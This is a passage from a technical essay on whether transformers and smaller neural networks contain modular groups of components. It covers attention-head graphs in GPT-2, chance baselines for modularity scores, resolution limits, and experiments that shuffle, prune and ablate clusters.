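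The composition score measures whether two heads could communicate, not whether they do. Two heads can have well-matched directions even if the later head never attends to the positions where the earlier one wrote something useful. Wang lists this as the first limitation of his method, but gives some evidence that the channels are used, at least between neurons. For neurons, C is the absolute value of the cosine between the direction one writes and the direction the other reads. Pairs with a C of at least 0.5 had a median absolute correlation of 0.31 in their activity on ordinary text, compared with 0.03 for random pairs.

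### Graphs of components, from their activity

The other main approach is to ignore the weights and record what the components do. Two heads get a strong link if their activity is related across many tokens. The simplest measure is co-activation, which Xu used to group heads. Other measures can produce very different graphs of the same model.

In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) had several language models write 100-token responses to prompts from six categories of cognitive task. They recorded the length of each head's output vector at every token, giving one series of numbers per head. They then examined what information the activity of each pair of heads gives about that pair's activity at the next token.

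Some of this information is redundant, so either head alone would provide it, and some is synergistic, so you need both heads to get it. For example, you can't tell whether two coins landed the same way up, or even make a better guess, until you've seen both. The usual rule takes redundancy to be the smaller of the amounts of information that each head provides alone, and synergy to be the amount they provide together minus the larger of those two. So if one head provides 0.5 bits, the other 0.3, and both together 0.9, the redundancy is 0.3 and the synergy is 0.4. The study applies a version of this rule to both time steps and measures information that stays redundant, or stays synergistic, from one token to the next. The study uses only pairs of heads because a full decomposition over all the heads at once is intractable, as *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*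 (2026) points out.

This gives two graphs with the same nodes. In every model that Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues examined, the redundancy graph had higher modularity, while the synergy graph had shorter paths. So whether a model looks modular depends partly on which relationship the edges represent.

The more modular graph may also be less important to the model's accuracy. The researchers ranked the heads from most synergistic to most redundant and added random noise to a quarter of them. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell most when they disturbed the most synergistic heads and least with the most redundant ones. You would expect this if redundant heads can compensate for each other. But synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers, so some of the difference could be due to the layers rather than the synergy.

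Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, applied the same approach to five models solving school mathematics problems. They call the two measures composition and preservation (this "composition" is unrelated to the composition score). The preservation graph, which corresponds to redundancy, again tended to be more clustered, though the difference was less sharp in Google's Gemma3-12B. They also removed heads one by one outside the first and last layers, and accuracy fell faster when they started with the heads that scored highest on composition.

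Zhang and colleagues put the modularity results in an appendix and say they don't treat them as primary evidence, because the results depend on how one builds and displays the graph. This caution seems appropriate. Both studies chose which heads to remove or disturb by rank, and neither tested a detected community. The graphs also reduce each head's output to its length, so two heads that write completely different information look alike if their outputs are similar in length.

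A third approach is to remove parts of the model, record which tasks suffer, and link the parts whose removal harms the same tasks. These links reflect function more directly than those in the other two approaches, but they depend on which tasks are tested. Two heads with different functions can look identical if none of the tasks distinguishes them.

| Graph | Node | Link | What a community would mean |
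|---|---|---|---|
| Attention map | Token or image patch | One token draws on another | Parts of one input that the model relates to each other |
| Weights | Head or neuron | One component's output directions match another's input directions | Components that could easily pass signals to one another |
| Co-activation | Head or neuron | Both are active on the same tokens or texts | Components that respond to the same inputs |
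| Task importance | Head, neuron or larger block | Removing either one harms the same tasks | Components that the same tasks depend on |

The last three graphs need not have the same communities. The two heads that perform induction, for example, may well share a community in one graph but not in another.

### Can a graph represent a transformer at all?

Some people doubt that any of these graphs describes a transformer well. One objection is that attention has no fixed size. A simple neural network is already a graph, because each weight connects the same two neurons on every input. In a transformer, the connections between positions change with the text, and longer texts have more of them. With a single token, a head can only attend to that token, so the attention graph is trivial. It isn't obvious how many tokens the graph should have.

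Partly because of this worry, a 2022 search for modules in OPT, a family of language models from Meta, compared the models' activations on ten texts instead of using graphs. Activations tended to be similar across machine learning papers and across some of the code, but not across news articles, and the search found no strong evidence for or against modules. Similar activations wouldn't have established whether the models had modules, because the same components could process every topic and produce different vectors for each.

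The composition score largely avoids this problem. Its graph has heads and neurons as nodes and uses only learned weights, so it is the same for a text of any length. However, it leaves out attention patterns. Wang shows that a head's action separates into an attention map, which moves information between positions and changes with every text, and a fixed matrix, which determines what information moves. The composition score covers the fixed weights, including those the head uses to compute its attention, but not the resulting map for a particular text.

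The other objection is that signals can cancel, which the composition score C doesn't account for. Community detection treats links as if they add up, so two strong links into a node count for more than one. But suppose two heads write along the same direction with opposite signs, and a later head reads that direction. When the two are equally active, the later head receives nothing from them. C squares every entry of the matrix, so it stays the same if the sign of everything a head writes is reversed. Both links would look strong, and an algorithm could easily put all three heads in one community. Graphs based on the length of a head's output have the same problem, since a length has no sign.

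Cancellation would matter less if components wrote in orthogonal directions. Heads and neurons in a trained transformer don't, so one suggestion is to redescribe each layer in terms of features that do. Two heads that cancel may still matter, because one may be correcting the other. An experimenter who removed both might see no change and conclude that neither matters, even though removing either one alone would change what the later head receives.

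## When does a high modularity score arise without real groups?

A community detection algorithm returns groups and a score for any graph, even one with random links. A modularity score (Q) therefore means little until you know the baseline, which is the score of a similar graph without groups. This baseline is often high. Wang built a graph of attention heads from GPT-2's weights, and the baseline for that graph is about the same as the score Wang reports.

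### Random graphs score well

A random graph can have a high Q because community detection algorithms choose the groups after looking at the links. They search a huge number of partitions for the one with the highest Q, and by luck some partitions have far more links inside their groups than average. If the groups were chosen before looking at the links, Q would be about zero, because it subtracts the share of within-group links expected by chance.

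Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral calculated the size of this effect in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*. In a random graph of 200 nodes where each pair is linked with probability 0.02, each node has about four links. If you divide the nodes at random into seven equal groups, each group will contain about 8 links. But there are more than 10¹⁵⁰ ways to divide them, and the best one typically has about 36 links in each group. That puts 63 percent of the links inside groups, compared with the 14 percent expected by chance, so Q is about 0.49. This is near the middle of the 0.3 to 0.7 range that Newman and Girvan gave as typical for networks with strong community structure.

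Reichardt and Bornholdt, in *When are networks truly modular?*, derived a formula for the score to expect from a random graph:

*Q ≈ 0.97 × √((1 − p) / pN)*

N is the number of nodes and p is the share of node pairs that are linked, so pN is roughly the average number of links per node. The score falls as the graph gets denser because chance variation averages out over more links. McDiarmid and Skerman (2018), in *Modularity of Erdős-Rényi random graphs*, later proved that the best score shrinks as 1/√(pN), up to a constant factor. Guimerà and colleagues had proposed a slightly faster decline, which the proof rules out.

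The formula is also relevant to the flower photographs that Anttila Ryderup and Hsu partitioned, where Q rose with the threshold for deleting links. A random graph with 196 nodes, the number of patches in a standard image, would score 0.07 with 100 links per node and 0.30 with ten, so deleting links raises Q even without real groups. This probably doesn't explain all of the tulips' score of 0.612, since a random graph would score that high only if it had as few as two or three links per patch.

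### GPT-2's score against chance

Wang linked two heads if at least one of their three composition scores was exceptional, and weighted the link by the number of exceptional scores. This produced 717 links among 133 of GPT-2's 144 heads. The Louvain algorithm divided these 133 heads into five communities of 19 to 38 heads, with a Q of 0.283.

Wang gives no randomised graph alongside this score, but a rough comparison takes only a few lines of arithmetic. The 133 heads form 8,778 pairs, so p is 717 / 8,778 = 0.082 and pN is 10.9. Reichardt and Bornholdt's formula then gives

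*Q ≈ 0.97 × √(0.918 / 10.9) = 0.28*

A random graph with as many nodes and links would therefore score about the same as GPT-2's graph. Two other estimates of the random graph's score are available, one lower and one higher. The formula of Guimerà and colleagues gives 0.27, and a second method from Reichardt and Bornholdt, which repeatedly splits the graph in two, gives a little over 0.3.

This is only a rough baseline, because the formula assumes that all links have equal weight and are equally likely to fall anywhere. In Wang's graph, 391 links have a weight of 1, 318 a weight of 2 and 8 a weight of 3. A search can reach a higher score by chance when weights are unequal, because it can choose groups that contain more of the heavy links. Adapting the formula to these weights, assuming they are assigned to links at random, raises the score expected by chance to about 0.30.

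Unequal degrees, by contrast, lower the modularity score expected by chance. *Partitioning and modularity of graphs with arbitrary degree distribution* reports that the score of a random graph varies with the average of √k divided by the average of k, where k is a node's number of links. If half the heads had 2 links and half had 20, the chance score would be roughly 0.25, about 11 percent lower than if every head had 11. Some heads in GPT-2 are hubs, so its chance score could be below 0.28.

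The score is therefore not evidence for or against groups among GPT-2's heads. Reichardt and Bornholdt give an example of real groups with an unremarkable score. They took 128 nodes in four equal groups, with 16 links per node. If the links ignored the groups, about four of each node's links would stay inside its own group. If seven do, the groups are real but score only 7/16 − 1/4 = 0.19, while a search on a purely random graph of this density should find a partition that scores about 0.23.

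Evidence that doesn't depend on the modularity score also points to structure in GPT-2. Wang reports that the five known induction heads fell into a single community in each of ten runs. If the 133 heads were assigned at random to communities of the reported sizes, all five would land together about once in 440 attempts. The partition has probably captured something about induction, even if its overall score is no better than chance.

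### Links that a transformer doesn't allow

The standard null model assumes that any two nodes could have a link. Good, de Montjoye and Clauset (2009) point out in *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts* that this assumption is rarely accurate for real networks. The assumption is wrong for transformers, where a head can send signals only to heads in later layers.

A community loses some Q for each pair of its heads that share a layer. This has little effect in GPT-2, because only 792 of the 10,296 possible pairs (one in thirteen) share a layer, but it does favour communities that span many layers. Wang reports that every community spans at least eight of the twelve layers. This is weak evidence about how GPT-2 is organised, because even 19 heads picked at random, the size of the smallest community, would come from about ten different layers.

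The direction of links probably matters more. Wang finds that heads in the first two layers mostly send links to many later heads, while heads in the middle and later layers mostly receive them. The standard null model uses only each head's total number of links. For two heads that each send links to 40 others, it predicts 40 × 40 / 1,434 = 1.1 links between them, even though both receive few links. It therefore predicts too few links elsewhere, mostly between senders and receivers, so a group that mixes the two can look denser than it should.

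The distance between layers also affects how often heads link. In Wang's graph, 6.4 percent of head pairs one layer apart have a link, compared with 13.9 percent of pairs ten layers apart. A null model for this kind of graph should allow only forward links, keep each head's incoming and outgoing links separate, and preserve the number of links between each pair of layers. It is hard to predict whether these constraints would raise or lower the chance score.

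Correlation graphs need a different correction. Suppose a researcher records 144 independently active heads over 1,000 tokens. The true correlations are all zero, but noise will typically put the measured ones off by about 0.03 in either direction. If the researcher uses their absolute values as link weights, the best partition will score about 0.06. If the researcher first keeps only the strongest 8 percent of the links, the result is close to a random graph, and the same formula gives about 0.27.

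The standard null model has another problem when applied to the correlations themselves. Here a head's "degree" is the sum of its correlations with all the heads, including itself. If every head's activity has the same variance, this sum measures how closely the head follows the total activity of all the heads, and kᵢkⱼ/2W is the correlation that heads i and j would have if they were related only through that total. For 144 independent heads, the null model gives a correlation of 1/144 for every pair, including a head paired with itself. The correct values are 0 for two different heads and 1 for a head with itself. If the self-correlations stay in the calculation, putting every head in its own group gives a Q of 0.99.

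In 2015, MacMahon and Garlaschelli proposed a replacement that uses the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, each of which measures how much of the total activity follows one shared pattern. With N independent series of T observations each, noise alone produces eigenvalues up to about (1 + √(N/T))², which is 1.9 for 144 heads and 1,000 tokens. Their method discards patterns whose eigenvalues fall below this limit. It can also discard the largest pattern, in which all the series rise and fall together, and it then looks for groups in what is left. The limit assumes independent observations, but successive tokens of a text are not independent, so the real limit would be higher for a language model.

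### A test that would decide

The direct way to find out whether 0.283 is high is to shuffle the links of GPT-2's graph while keeping everything that isn't in question. Each link runs from an earlier head to a later one, so the procedure could go like this:

1. Pick two links of equal weight, from A to B and from C to D, where B and D are in the same layer.
2. Replace them with links from A to D and from C to B, unless either pair already has a link.
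3. Repeat this thousands of times, until little of the original arrangement is left.
4. Run Louvain on the shuffled graph with the same settings as on the real one, and record Q.
5. Do all of this again for, say, 1,000 shuffled graphs.

Every swap preserves the number of links into and out of each head, their weights, and the number of links between each pair of layers. If the real graph scored higher than nearly all the shuffled ones, its heads would be more grouped than their degrees and layers can explain. Louvain's result varies from run to run (Wang's ten runs ranged from 0.264 to 0.285), so the comparison should use the same number of runs for every graph.

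Reichardt and Bornholdt describe a simpler version of this comparison and warn that the result depends on the algorithm used to find the groups. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Network Modularity* applied a similar test to a gene network from the bacterium *E. coli*, with 328 nodes and 456 links. It shuffled the links while preserving each node's number of incoming links, outgoing links and links to itself. The real network was more modular than the shuffled ones, though on a different measure of modularity. The whole test should take minutes to run on a graph as small as GPT-2's.

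But a graph can pass this test and still have no separate groups. Guimerà and colleagues show that regular grids score highly, because a node's neighbours are also close to one another. For example, a grid might have 12 by 12 nodes, each linked to the nodes directly above, below, left and right. Cutting it into nine square blocks of 16 nodes gives a Q of 0.71, even though nothing in the grid marks the boundaries between blocks. A random graph with as many nodes and links would score only about 0.5.

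Something similar could happen with attention heads. If the directions in which heads read and write varied gradually from head to head, heads with similar directions would share many partners. An algorithm would then divide this continuous range into communities with arbitrary boundaries, even though the links would be far from random.

### Many partitions with nearly the same score

Good and colleagues found that many partitions can have almost the same modularity score even when a graph has obvious groups. So although moving arbitrary boundaries should lower the score only slightly, a small drop doesn't show that the boundaries are arbitrary.

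Suppose a graph has k groups of about equal size with few links between them. Merging two of those groups lowers Q by at most 2/k², which is 0.005 for 20 groups. If the graph is connected, there are at least 2ᵏ⁻¹ ways to combine the groups. For 20 groups, the number is between about 524,000 and 52 trillion, depending on which groups are linked to each other. A search could stop at any of these partitions and report a score close to the maximum.

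Good and colleagues also sampled about 1,200 partitions of a 482-node metabolic network from the bacterium *Treponema pallidum*. They tested whether the high-scoring partitions disagreed only about small groups, which would hardly matter. They merged all but the nine largest groups in each partition into one, which removed any disagreement about the rest. The average distance between partitions fell by only 0.05 percent, so the partitions disagreed about the largest groups, which a researcher would be most likely to interpret.

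GPT-2's head graph looks better in this respect. With five communities, merging two can lower modularity by up to 0.08, which is not negligible. Nine of Wang's ten runs found five communities and the other found six. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) between the first run and the others averaged 0.84, with a low of 0.67, so the runs mostly agree but some heads change communities.

Judging an ARI of 0.84 requires knowing how well repeated runs agree on the shuffled graphs. If they agreed much less, the stability of Wang's communities would be better evidence for groups than their Q. That stability would also be evidence against the heads forming a continuous range, since a search on the grid could place the boundaries differently each time.

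A researcher can also run the algorithm many times and record how often each pair of heads ends up in the same community, rather than look for a single best partition. The method in *Scalable detection of statistically significant communities and hierarchies, using message-passing for modularity* (2014) builds on this idea by looking for what many high-scoring partitions have in common. In a random graph, these partitions have little in common.

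Good and colleagues also warn about comparing scores between graphs. As a sparse network gains more modules of the same size, its best Q approaches 1, however modest each module is. They suggest this explains the Q of 0.984 that Blondel and colleagues found for a web graph with 118 million nodes. A large language model has many more heads than GPT-2 small, so a higher Q wouldn't necessarily mean it was more modular.

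### Small groups disappear into larger ones

Even when a graph has real groups, maximizing Q can miss them and return mixtures of them with a high score.

Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, use a ring of cliques as their example. A clique is a group in which every node has a link to every other. Take 30 cliques of five nodes each, and connect each clique to the next with a single link. Each clique has 10 internal links, so the graph has 300 links inside cliques and 30 between them. Anyone would call each clique a group, and that partition scores

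*Q = 300/330 − 30 × (22/660)² = 0.909 − 0.033 = 0.876*

Here 22 is the total degree of a clique: its 10 internal links count twice, and it has two links to its neighbours. If you merge neighbouring cliques into 15 pairs, another 15 links fall inside groups, and each group has a total degree of 44:

*Q = 315/330 − 15 × (44/660)² = 0.955 − 0.067 = 0.888*

The merged pairs score higher, so an algorithm that finds the highest Q will not return the cliques.

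This happens because two neighbouring cliques share one link, which is more than the 22 × 22 / 660 = 0.73 links expected by chance, so merging them raises Q. In a ring of 20 cliques, the expected number would be 1.1, and the cliques would stay separate. With more than 66 cliques, even groups of three score higher than pairs. The groups found in one part of a graph by maximizing Q therefore depend on how large the rest of the graph is.

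The same thing happened in real networks. Fortunato and Barthélemy maximized Q for the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 306 neurons and 2,345 links in their data, and found four modules with a Q of 0.40. They then searched inside each module and found 15 smaller ones in total. Each of these had more internal links than chance predicts, but dividing the network into these 15 modules gave a lower Q of 0.36.

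Fortunato and Barthélemy's rule of thumb is that, in a graph with L links, a detected module with fewer than about √(2L) internal links may be a merger of smaller modules, however clear those are. GPT-2's head graph has 717 links, so the threshold is about 38 internal links.

A circuit of five heads has at most 10 internal links, far below 38. Wang's five induction heads can have at most 8, because two pairs of them share a layer. Suppose two circuits of five heads each have all 10 internal links, and every head has the average number of links, about 10.8. Each circuit then has a total degree of 54, and the number of links expected between them by chance is 54 × 54 / 1,434 = 2.0. Merging the circuits would therefore raise Q if at least three of the 25 possible links between them existed.

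Maximizing Q can also merge a small circuit into a large community if more links run between them than expected by chance, so it is unsurprising that the five induction heads ended up in a community of 30. Without further tests, one can't tell whether those 30 heads are a single unit or several merged circuits.

Wang's communities must be larger than the warning size on average. The reported Q and community sizes imply that about half of the link weight is inside communities, or roughly 70 links per community. But the rule of thumb assumes groups with hardly any outside links. In Wang's graph, the other half of the weight runs between communities, and groups with many outside links can merge even when each has up to L/4 internal links, which is 179 here.

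Searching again inside each community can find smaller groups, but Fortunato and Barthélemy caution that this ignores all the links between communities and isn't guaranteed to be accurate. Raising the resolution parameter γ also gives smaller groups, but the right value is unknown.

Some weighted graphs avoid the problem. Good and colleagues modified the ring of cliques by replacing each clique's external links with many weak links, spread evenly over all the other cliques. Any two cliques then have less weight between them than chance predicts, so merging them never raises modularity. A dense graph that keeps every weak correlation between heads might therefore resolve smaller groups than a graph that keeps only the strongest links.

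### Description or inference?

Many of these problems come from using Q to answer a question it wasn't built for. Peixoto (2021) distinguishes descriptive methods, which look for groups that fit some definition, from inferential methods, which ask what process could have produced the links and whether groups are needed to explain them. Maximizing Q is descriptive, and Peixoto argues that researchers should generally avoid descriptive methods when they want to draw inferences. One chapter of *Descriptive vs. Inferential Community Detection in Networks* is titled "Modularity maximization considered harmful".

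Peixoto suggests deciding which kind of method you need by asking whether your conclusions would be less useful if you learned, after finding communities, that the links were completely random. That wouldn't matter if you only wanted to arrange 133 heads in a readable diagram, but it would if you wanted to say that training had organised GPT-2's heads into five groups.

The usual inferential method is to fit a stochastic block model and penalize complexity. *Bayesian stochastic blockmodeling* (Peixoto, 2017) explains how this prevents overfitting. The graph of two triangles joined by one link, from the explanation of modularity above, shows roughly how it works. Describing its links takes 15.0 bits if all six nodes are in one group, but only 4.5 bits if you already know the triangles and the link probabilities, a saving of 10.4 bits. However, you also have to describe the groups. There are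 31 ways to divide six nodes into two groups, so specifying one takes 5.0 bits, and the extra link probability takes some more. The groups are justified only if the total description is still shorter than it would be with one group. In a random graph it usually isn't, and the method returns a single group.

Good and colleagues note that several block-model methods also merge small groups, though *Community detection in networks* describes a nested version that can find smaller ones. These methods also depend on the model describing the graph reasonably well. A plain block model might just divide GPT-2's heads into early senders and late receivers.

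Others defended the variety of methods before Peixoto's critique. *Different approaches to community detection* (Rosvall, Delvenne and colleagues, 2017) argues that people look for communities for different reasons and should choose an algorithm to suit their purpose. *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks* (2016) calls the diversity of definitions a strength, since networks that arise in different ways needn't follow the same principles. *Evaluating Overfit and Underfit in Models of Network Community Structure* (2018), which compares 16 methods, cites a theorem that no method can be the best on every graph, which is a reason for caution about any universal recommendation.

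These arguments support using modularity to describe a network, but they don't justify inferring from a high score that the network has real groups. Someone who follows Rosvall and colleagues' advice and wants to know whether a transformer has any groups would still need a method that can return a result of no groups.

A stronger defence is that modularity has more to do with inference than the distinction suggests. Newman (2016), in *Modularity optimization and maximum likelihood are equivalent*, proved that maximizing Q gives the same groups as fitting a particular block model, provided γ has the right value. In this model every group has the same excess of internal links, relative to its members' degrees. The proof also supplies the value:

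*γ = (a − b) / (ln a − ln b)*

Here a is the number of links inside groups divided by the number expected by chance, and b is the same ratio for links between groups. For the two triangles, a is 6/3.5 = 1.71 and b is 1/3.5 = 0.29, so γ is 0.80. This is a principled way to choose γ if the groups are equally dense.

Newman's result shows that maximizing Q fits a model with groups, but doesn't check whether a model without groups would explain the links almost as well. The shuffling test partly checks this. Another test is to hide some links, find groups in the rest, and see whether those groups predict the hidden links better than degrees and layers do.

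Chance also affects the links in a transformer's graph, even though the model's weights are known exactly and have no sampling error. Training the same model from different random starting weights would produce different links, and Wang's selection rule allows up to about 5 percent false links.

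## Do clusters in smaller neural networks have separate functions?

Several years before Wang built his graph of GPT-2's heads, researchers compared trained networks with shuffled versions of the same networks. They worked mostly with small image classifiers, and some also removed the clusters and measured the damage. Those experiments show how often a cluster that is stronger than chance would produce also has its own function, though they don't establish how transformers are organised.

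The classifiers are either perceptrons or convolutional networks. In a perceptron, which here means a whole network rather than one component of a transformer, every neuron can send signals to every neuron in the next layer. A convolutional network slides many small filters over an image, and researchers treat each filter's output as one neuron.

### Trained networks against their shuffles

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) linked neurons in adjacent layers, using the absolute value of the weight between them as the strength of the link. It divided each graph into 12 clusters with spectral clustering and scored the result by its normalised cut, where lower is better. This score divided by 12 is the probability that a link leaves its cluster, if you pick a cluster at random and then pick one of its links in proportion to weight.

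For the baseline, they shuffled the weights within each layer, then clustered and scored the shuffled network, repeating this 50 times per network. They also pruned many of the networks by deleting 90 percent of the weights late in training. Pruning lowers the score of the shuffled networks too.

The differences were reliable but small. Perceptrons trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, scored 10.02 on average, compared with 10.17 for their shuffles. These scores mean that 84 percent of link weight left the cluster in the trained networks and 85 percent in the shuffles. The gap was larger in pruned networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. In those networks, 70 percent of link weight left the cluster, compared with 77 percent in the shuffles. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* describes such networks as still "rather monolithic"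 in absolute terms.

The table shows how many networks beat all 50 of their shuffles. L1 and L2 penalize large weights based on their absolute values and squares, respectively. VGG is a larger convolutional design, trained here on small colour photographs. The other columns combine networks trained on digits with those trained on pictures of clothing.

| Training method | Perceptrons, unpruned | Perceptrons, pruned | Small convolutional, unpruned | Small convolutional, pruned | VGG, unpruned | VGG, pruned |
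|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Dropout | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| L1 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| L2 | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Dropout and L2 | – | – | – | – | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

Clusterability therefore depends heavily on the type of network and how it was trained. Pruning never helped the small convolutional networks, but VGG rarely beat its shuffles without pruning. Filan and colleagues also tested six large networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. All six beat at least 99 of their 100 shuffles, though sometimes narrowly. ResNet-50, for example, scored 4.13, while its shuffles averaged 4.19.

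The zeros for L1 may reflect how normalised cut behaves more than how the networks are organised. Pruned L1 perceptrons scored 10.06 on digits, while their shuffled versions averaged 2.72, far below any other perceptron in the table. Normalised cut can drop close to zero when a few tiny groups of neurons are almost disconnected from the rest. Filan and colleagues saw this in some L2 networks and retrained them until it no longer occurred. Shuffling an L1 network may create many such groups.

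The number of clusters also matters. In a separate test on 40 pruned perceptrons with 320 shuffles each, 37 of them beat every shuffle when divided into four clusters, but none did when divided into two.

This baseline is also weaker than the shuffling test proposed above for GPT-2 because it doesn't preserve each neuron's total link weight. Some of the difference between a network and its shuffles could therefore come from a few strongly connected neurons rather than from groups. A stricter version for pruned networks shuffled only the surviving weights and kept the pattern of connections intact. The networks tested still clustered more strongly than these shuffles, but this version doesn't preserve each neuron's total weight either.

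### What makes a network clusterable?

Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters form when different parts of a network compute different things. To test this, they squeezed two digits side by side into each image. In one version of the task, the two digits were the same and the network had to name the digit. In the other, the digits were random and the network had to give the last digit of their sum, so it could benefit from recognising each one separately before combining them. They did the same with the clothing pictures, which also have numbered classes. Counting measurements both before and after pruning, the networks trained on sums clustered more strongly than all their shuffled versions in 20 of 20 cases, compared with 13 of 20 for the networks trained on matching pairs.

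Another of their experiments, however, gave evidence against separate functions. They trained a network on a mix of digits and pictures of vertical lines, which it had to count. If separate regions had handled the two kinds of image, the network should have been more clusterable than one trained on either kind alone. But its score of 7.96 fell between those of the networks trained only on lines (7.36) and only on digits (8.88).

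One test trained networks on images of random pixels with random labels. With 60,000 images, the networks couldn't learn the labels, and none of the 20 was more clusterable than all of its shuffles. With only 3,000, all ten networks trained without dropout memorised the labels, and all ten were more clusterable than all of their shuffles, by a wider margin than the networks trained on real digits. So clusterability comes from learning, not just from running the training algorithm. But random labels have no sub-tasks that a person would recognise, so a network can evidently become clusterable without dividing its work into meaningful parts.

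Dropout may produce clusters for a different reason. Lange and colleagues trained 270 small digit classifiers with varying amounts of dropout, L1 and L2, and kept the 249 that reached 80 percent accuracy. Within each layer, they maximized Q to group neurons that behaved similarly. Dropout raised Q far more than L1 or L2 did, although they had expected it to lower Q by spreading each function over many neurons. The number of clusters barely changed.

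Their explanation is that dropout makes neurons near-copies of one another, perhaps so that the next layer still gets the information when one is off. A group of copies is easy to cluster, but it might only perform the function of a single neuron. They suggest this could also explain why dropout makes the weights more clusterable. That is plausible, though they measured behaviour rather than weights.

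### Does removing a cluster do unusual damage?

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested clusters by removing them. They used five types of image classifier and clustered each in four ways: by weights or by correlations in activity, and across the whole network or layer by layer. This gave 20 combinations. For each one, the procedure went like this:

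1. Split every cluster by layer, because layers at different depths represent different things.
2. Remove one of these pieces by setting all weights into and out of its neurons to zero, and record the drop in accuracy.
3. Do the same for 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.
4. Rank the piece among the random groups by how much damage its removal caused.

They combined the ranks into a statistic that averages 0.98 if clusters are no different from random groups. It was significantly higher in 19 of the 20 combinations. This is weaker evidence that clusters matter than it appears, because the statistic gives much more weight to high ranks than to low ones. A piece that does more damage than all 19 random groups counts as 3.69 in the average, and one that does less than all of them counts as 0.03. If 8 of 20 pieces rank above all their random groups and the other 12 rank below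 all of theirs, the statistic is 1.49, even though most of the pieces matter less than random groups.

Something like this seems to have happened. Hod and colleagues also compared the damage from removing each piece with the average damage from removing its random groups. Counting only differences of more than two standard errors, the clusters were more important than random groups in only five of the 20 combinations and less important in six. Four of the five favourable results came from one network, a version of VGG trained on ImageNet, where removing a cluster did very roughly 13 to 50 percent more damage than removing a random group.

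Clustering finds more groups of high importance than chance would, but the typical cluster is often no more important than a random group. This makes clustering useful for choosing which groups to study, as Hod and colleagues recommend, though they note that their method can't identify what a group does.

A group of neurons may be very important without having a separate function, since removing it could harm everything the network does. The researchers therefore checked whether removing a cluster hurt some classes of image more than others. The clusters were significantly more selective than random groups in only two of the 20 combinations. In all 20, removing a cluster affected the classes more evenly, on average, than removing a random group did. This was true even of the ImageNet version of VGG, where removing clusters did more damage overall.

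Clusters may specialise in features that many classes share, such as edges or textures, rather than in particular classes. Removing an edge-detecting cluster would then reduce accuracy on every class. To look for this kind of specialisation, Hod and colleagues generated an image for each cluster that activated it as strongly as possible. If one image can strongly activate a whole group of neurons, they probably respond to related features. On a slightly different set of networks, the clusters did significantly better on this test than random groups in 15 of 20 combinations.

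This result is largely expected for clusters based on correlated activity, since neurons that respond together should be excited by the same image. The clusters based only on weights are stronger evidence, and they did significantly better in seven of ten combinations. The weights between neurons therefore carry information about what the neurons respond to.

The clearest match between clusters and a task came from perceptrons trained to add two digits shown in one image. Almost all the first-layer clusters responded mainly to either the left or the right digit, far more so than random groups did. But first-layer neurons take pixels directly as input, so this shows that the network separates its inputs at the start, not that it keeps the two computations separate. The comparison also relied on correlations with pixels, not on the effects of removing clusters.

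The near-copies of neurons that dropout produces could instead explain the removal results. If a cluster contains every copy of an important neuron, removing that cluster does a lot of damage, while removing a random group usually leaves some copies in place. Hod and colleagues therefore trained versions of VGG without dropout or L2 regularization, which should contain fewer copies. The rank statistic stayed above its chance value for three of the four clustering methods, so near-copies probably don't fully explain the results.

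In an early experiment, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* also tested how clusters depend on each other by removing pairs of important pieces from different layers of one perceptron. If removing piece X did little further damage once piece Y was gone, the paper inferred that X sends its information through Y. This is a sensible way to test whether linked pieces work together, but there is another explanation. If removing Y has already ruined the network's accuracy, removing X may not be able to lower it much further.

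### Inputs and effects give different groups

Grouping neurons by what they respond to assumes that neurons with similar inputs also do similar things. Lange and colleagues tested this by comparing two families of similarity measures on the same neurons. Two neurons are similar on an "upstream" measure if their activity varies together across images or if they are sensitive to the same pixels. They are similar on a "downstream" measure if changes in their activity have similar effects on the network's output, or if the effect of one on the network's error depends on the other.

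For example, two neurons might both respond to a loop at the top of a digit, but one raises the score for "9" and the other for "8". An upstream measure would group them, but a downstream measure might not.

Lange and colleagues used four measures from each family, which gave eight partitions of every layer. Partitions from the same family usually agreed well, but those from different families agreed very little. The same split appeared in 500 untrained networks, and training reduced it only slightly, so it comes partly from the measures themselves and isn't a sign that training sorts neurons into two kinds of module. Because the families disagree, a researcher can't choose a measure for convenience and assume that the others would give the same groups.

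This matters for transformers because co-activation is an upstream measure, while ablation tests downstream effects. If upstream and downstream groups differ as much among attention heads as among these neurons, many clusters of co-active heads will fail an ablation test, even if the model has functional modules.

You can also look for modules by function alone, without a graph. In 2021, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber proposed doing this by training a mask, which switches off most of a network's weights and leaves the rest unchanged. The mask is trained so that the reduced network performs one sub-task as well as possible. The remaining weights are the candidate module for that sub-task, wherever they are in the network.

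A mask can also create a function that the network didn't have. Researchers have found masks that make untrained, random networks perform well. Béna and Goodman, who used a similar method, checked for this and found that masks performed substantially better on trained networks. Without such a check, a mask's success might be due more to the search that found it than to what the network had learned.

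### How separate do two parts have to be?

All these studies began with a network and looked for its clusters. Béna and Goodman instead set the number of connections between the halves of their two-part networks, so they could measure how separate the halves had to be before each specialised in its own digit.

The modularity of such a network follows from p, the share of possible connections between the halves that exist. If each half has n neurons, there are 2n² connections inside the halves and 2pn² between them. The share inside is therefore 1/(1 + p), and chance predicts one half, so

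*Q = 1/(1 + p) − 1/2 = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))*

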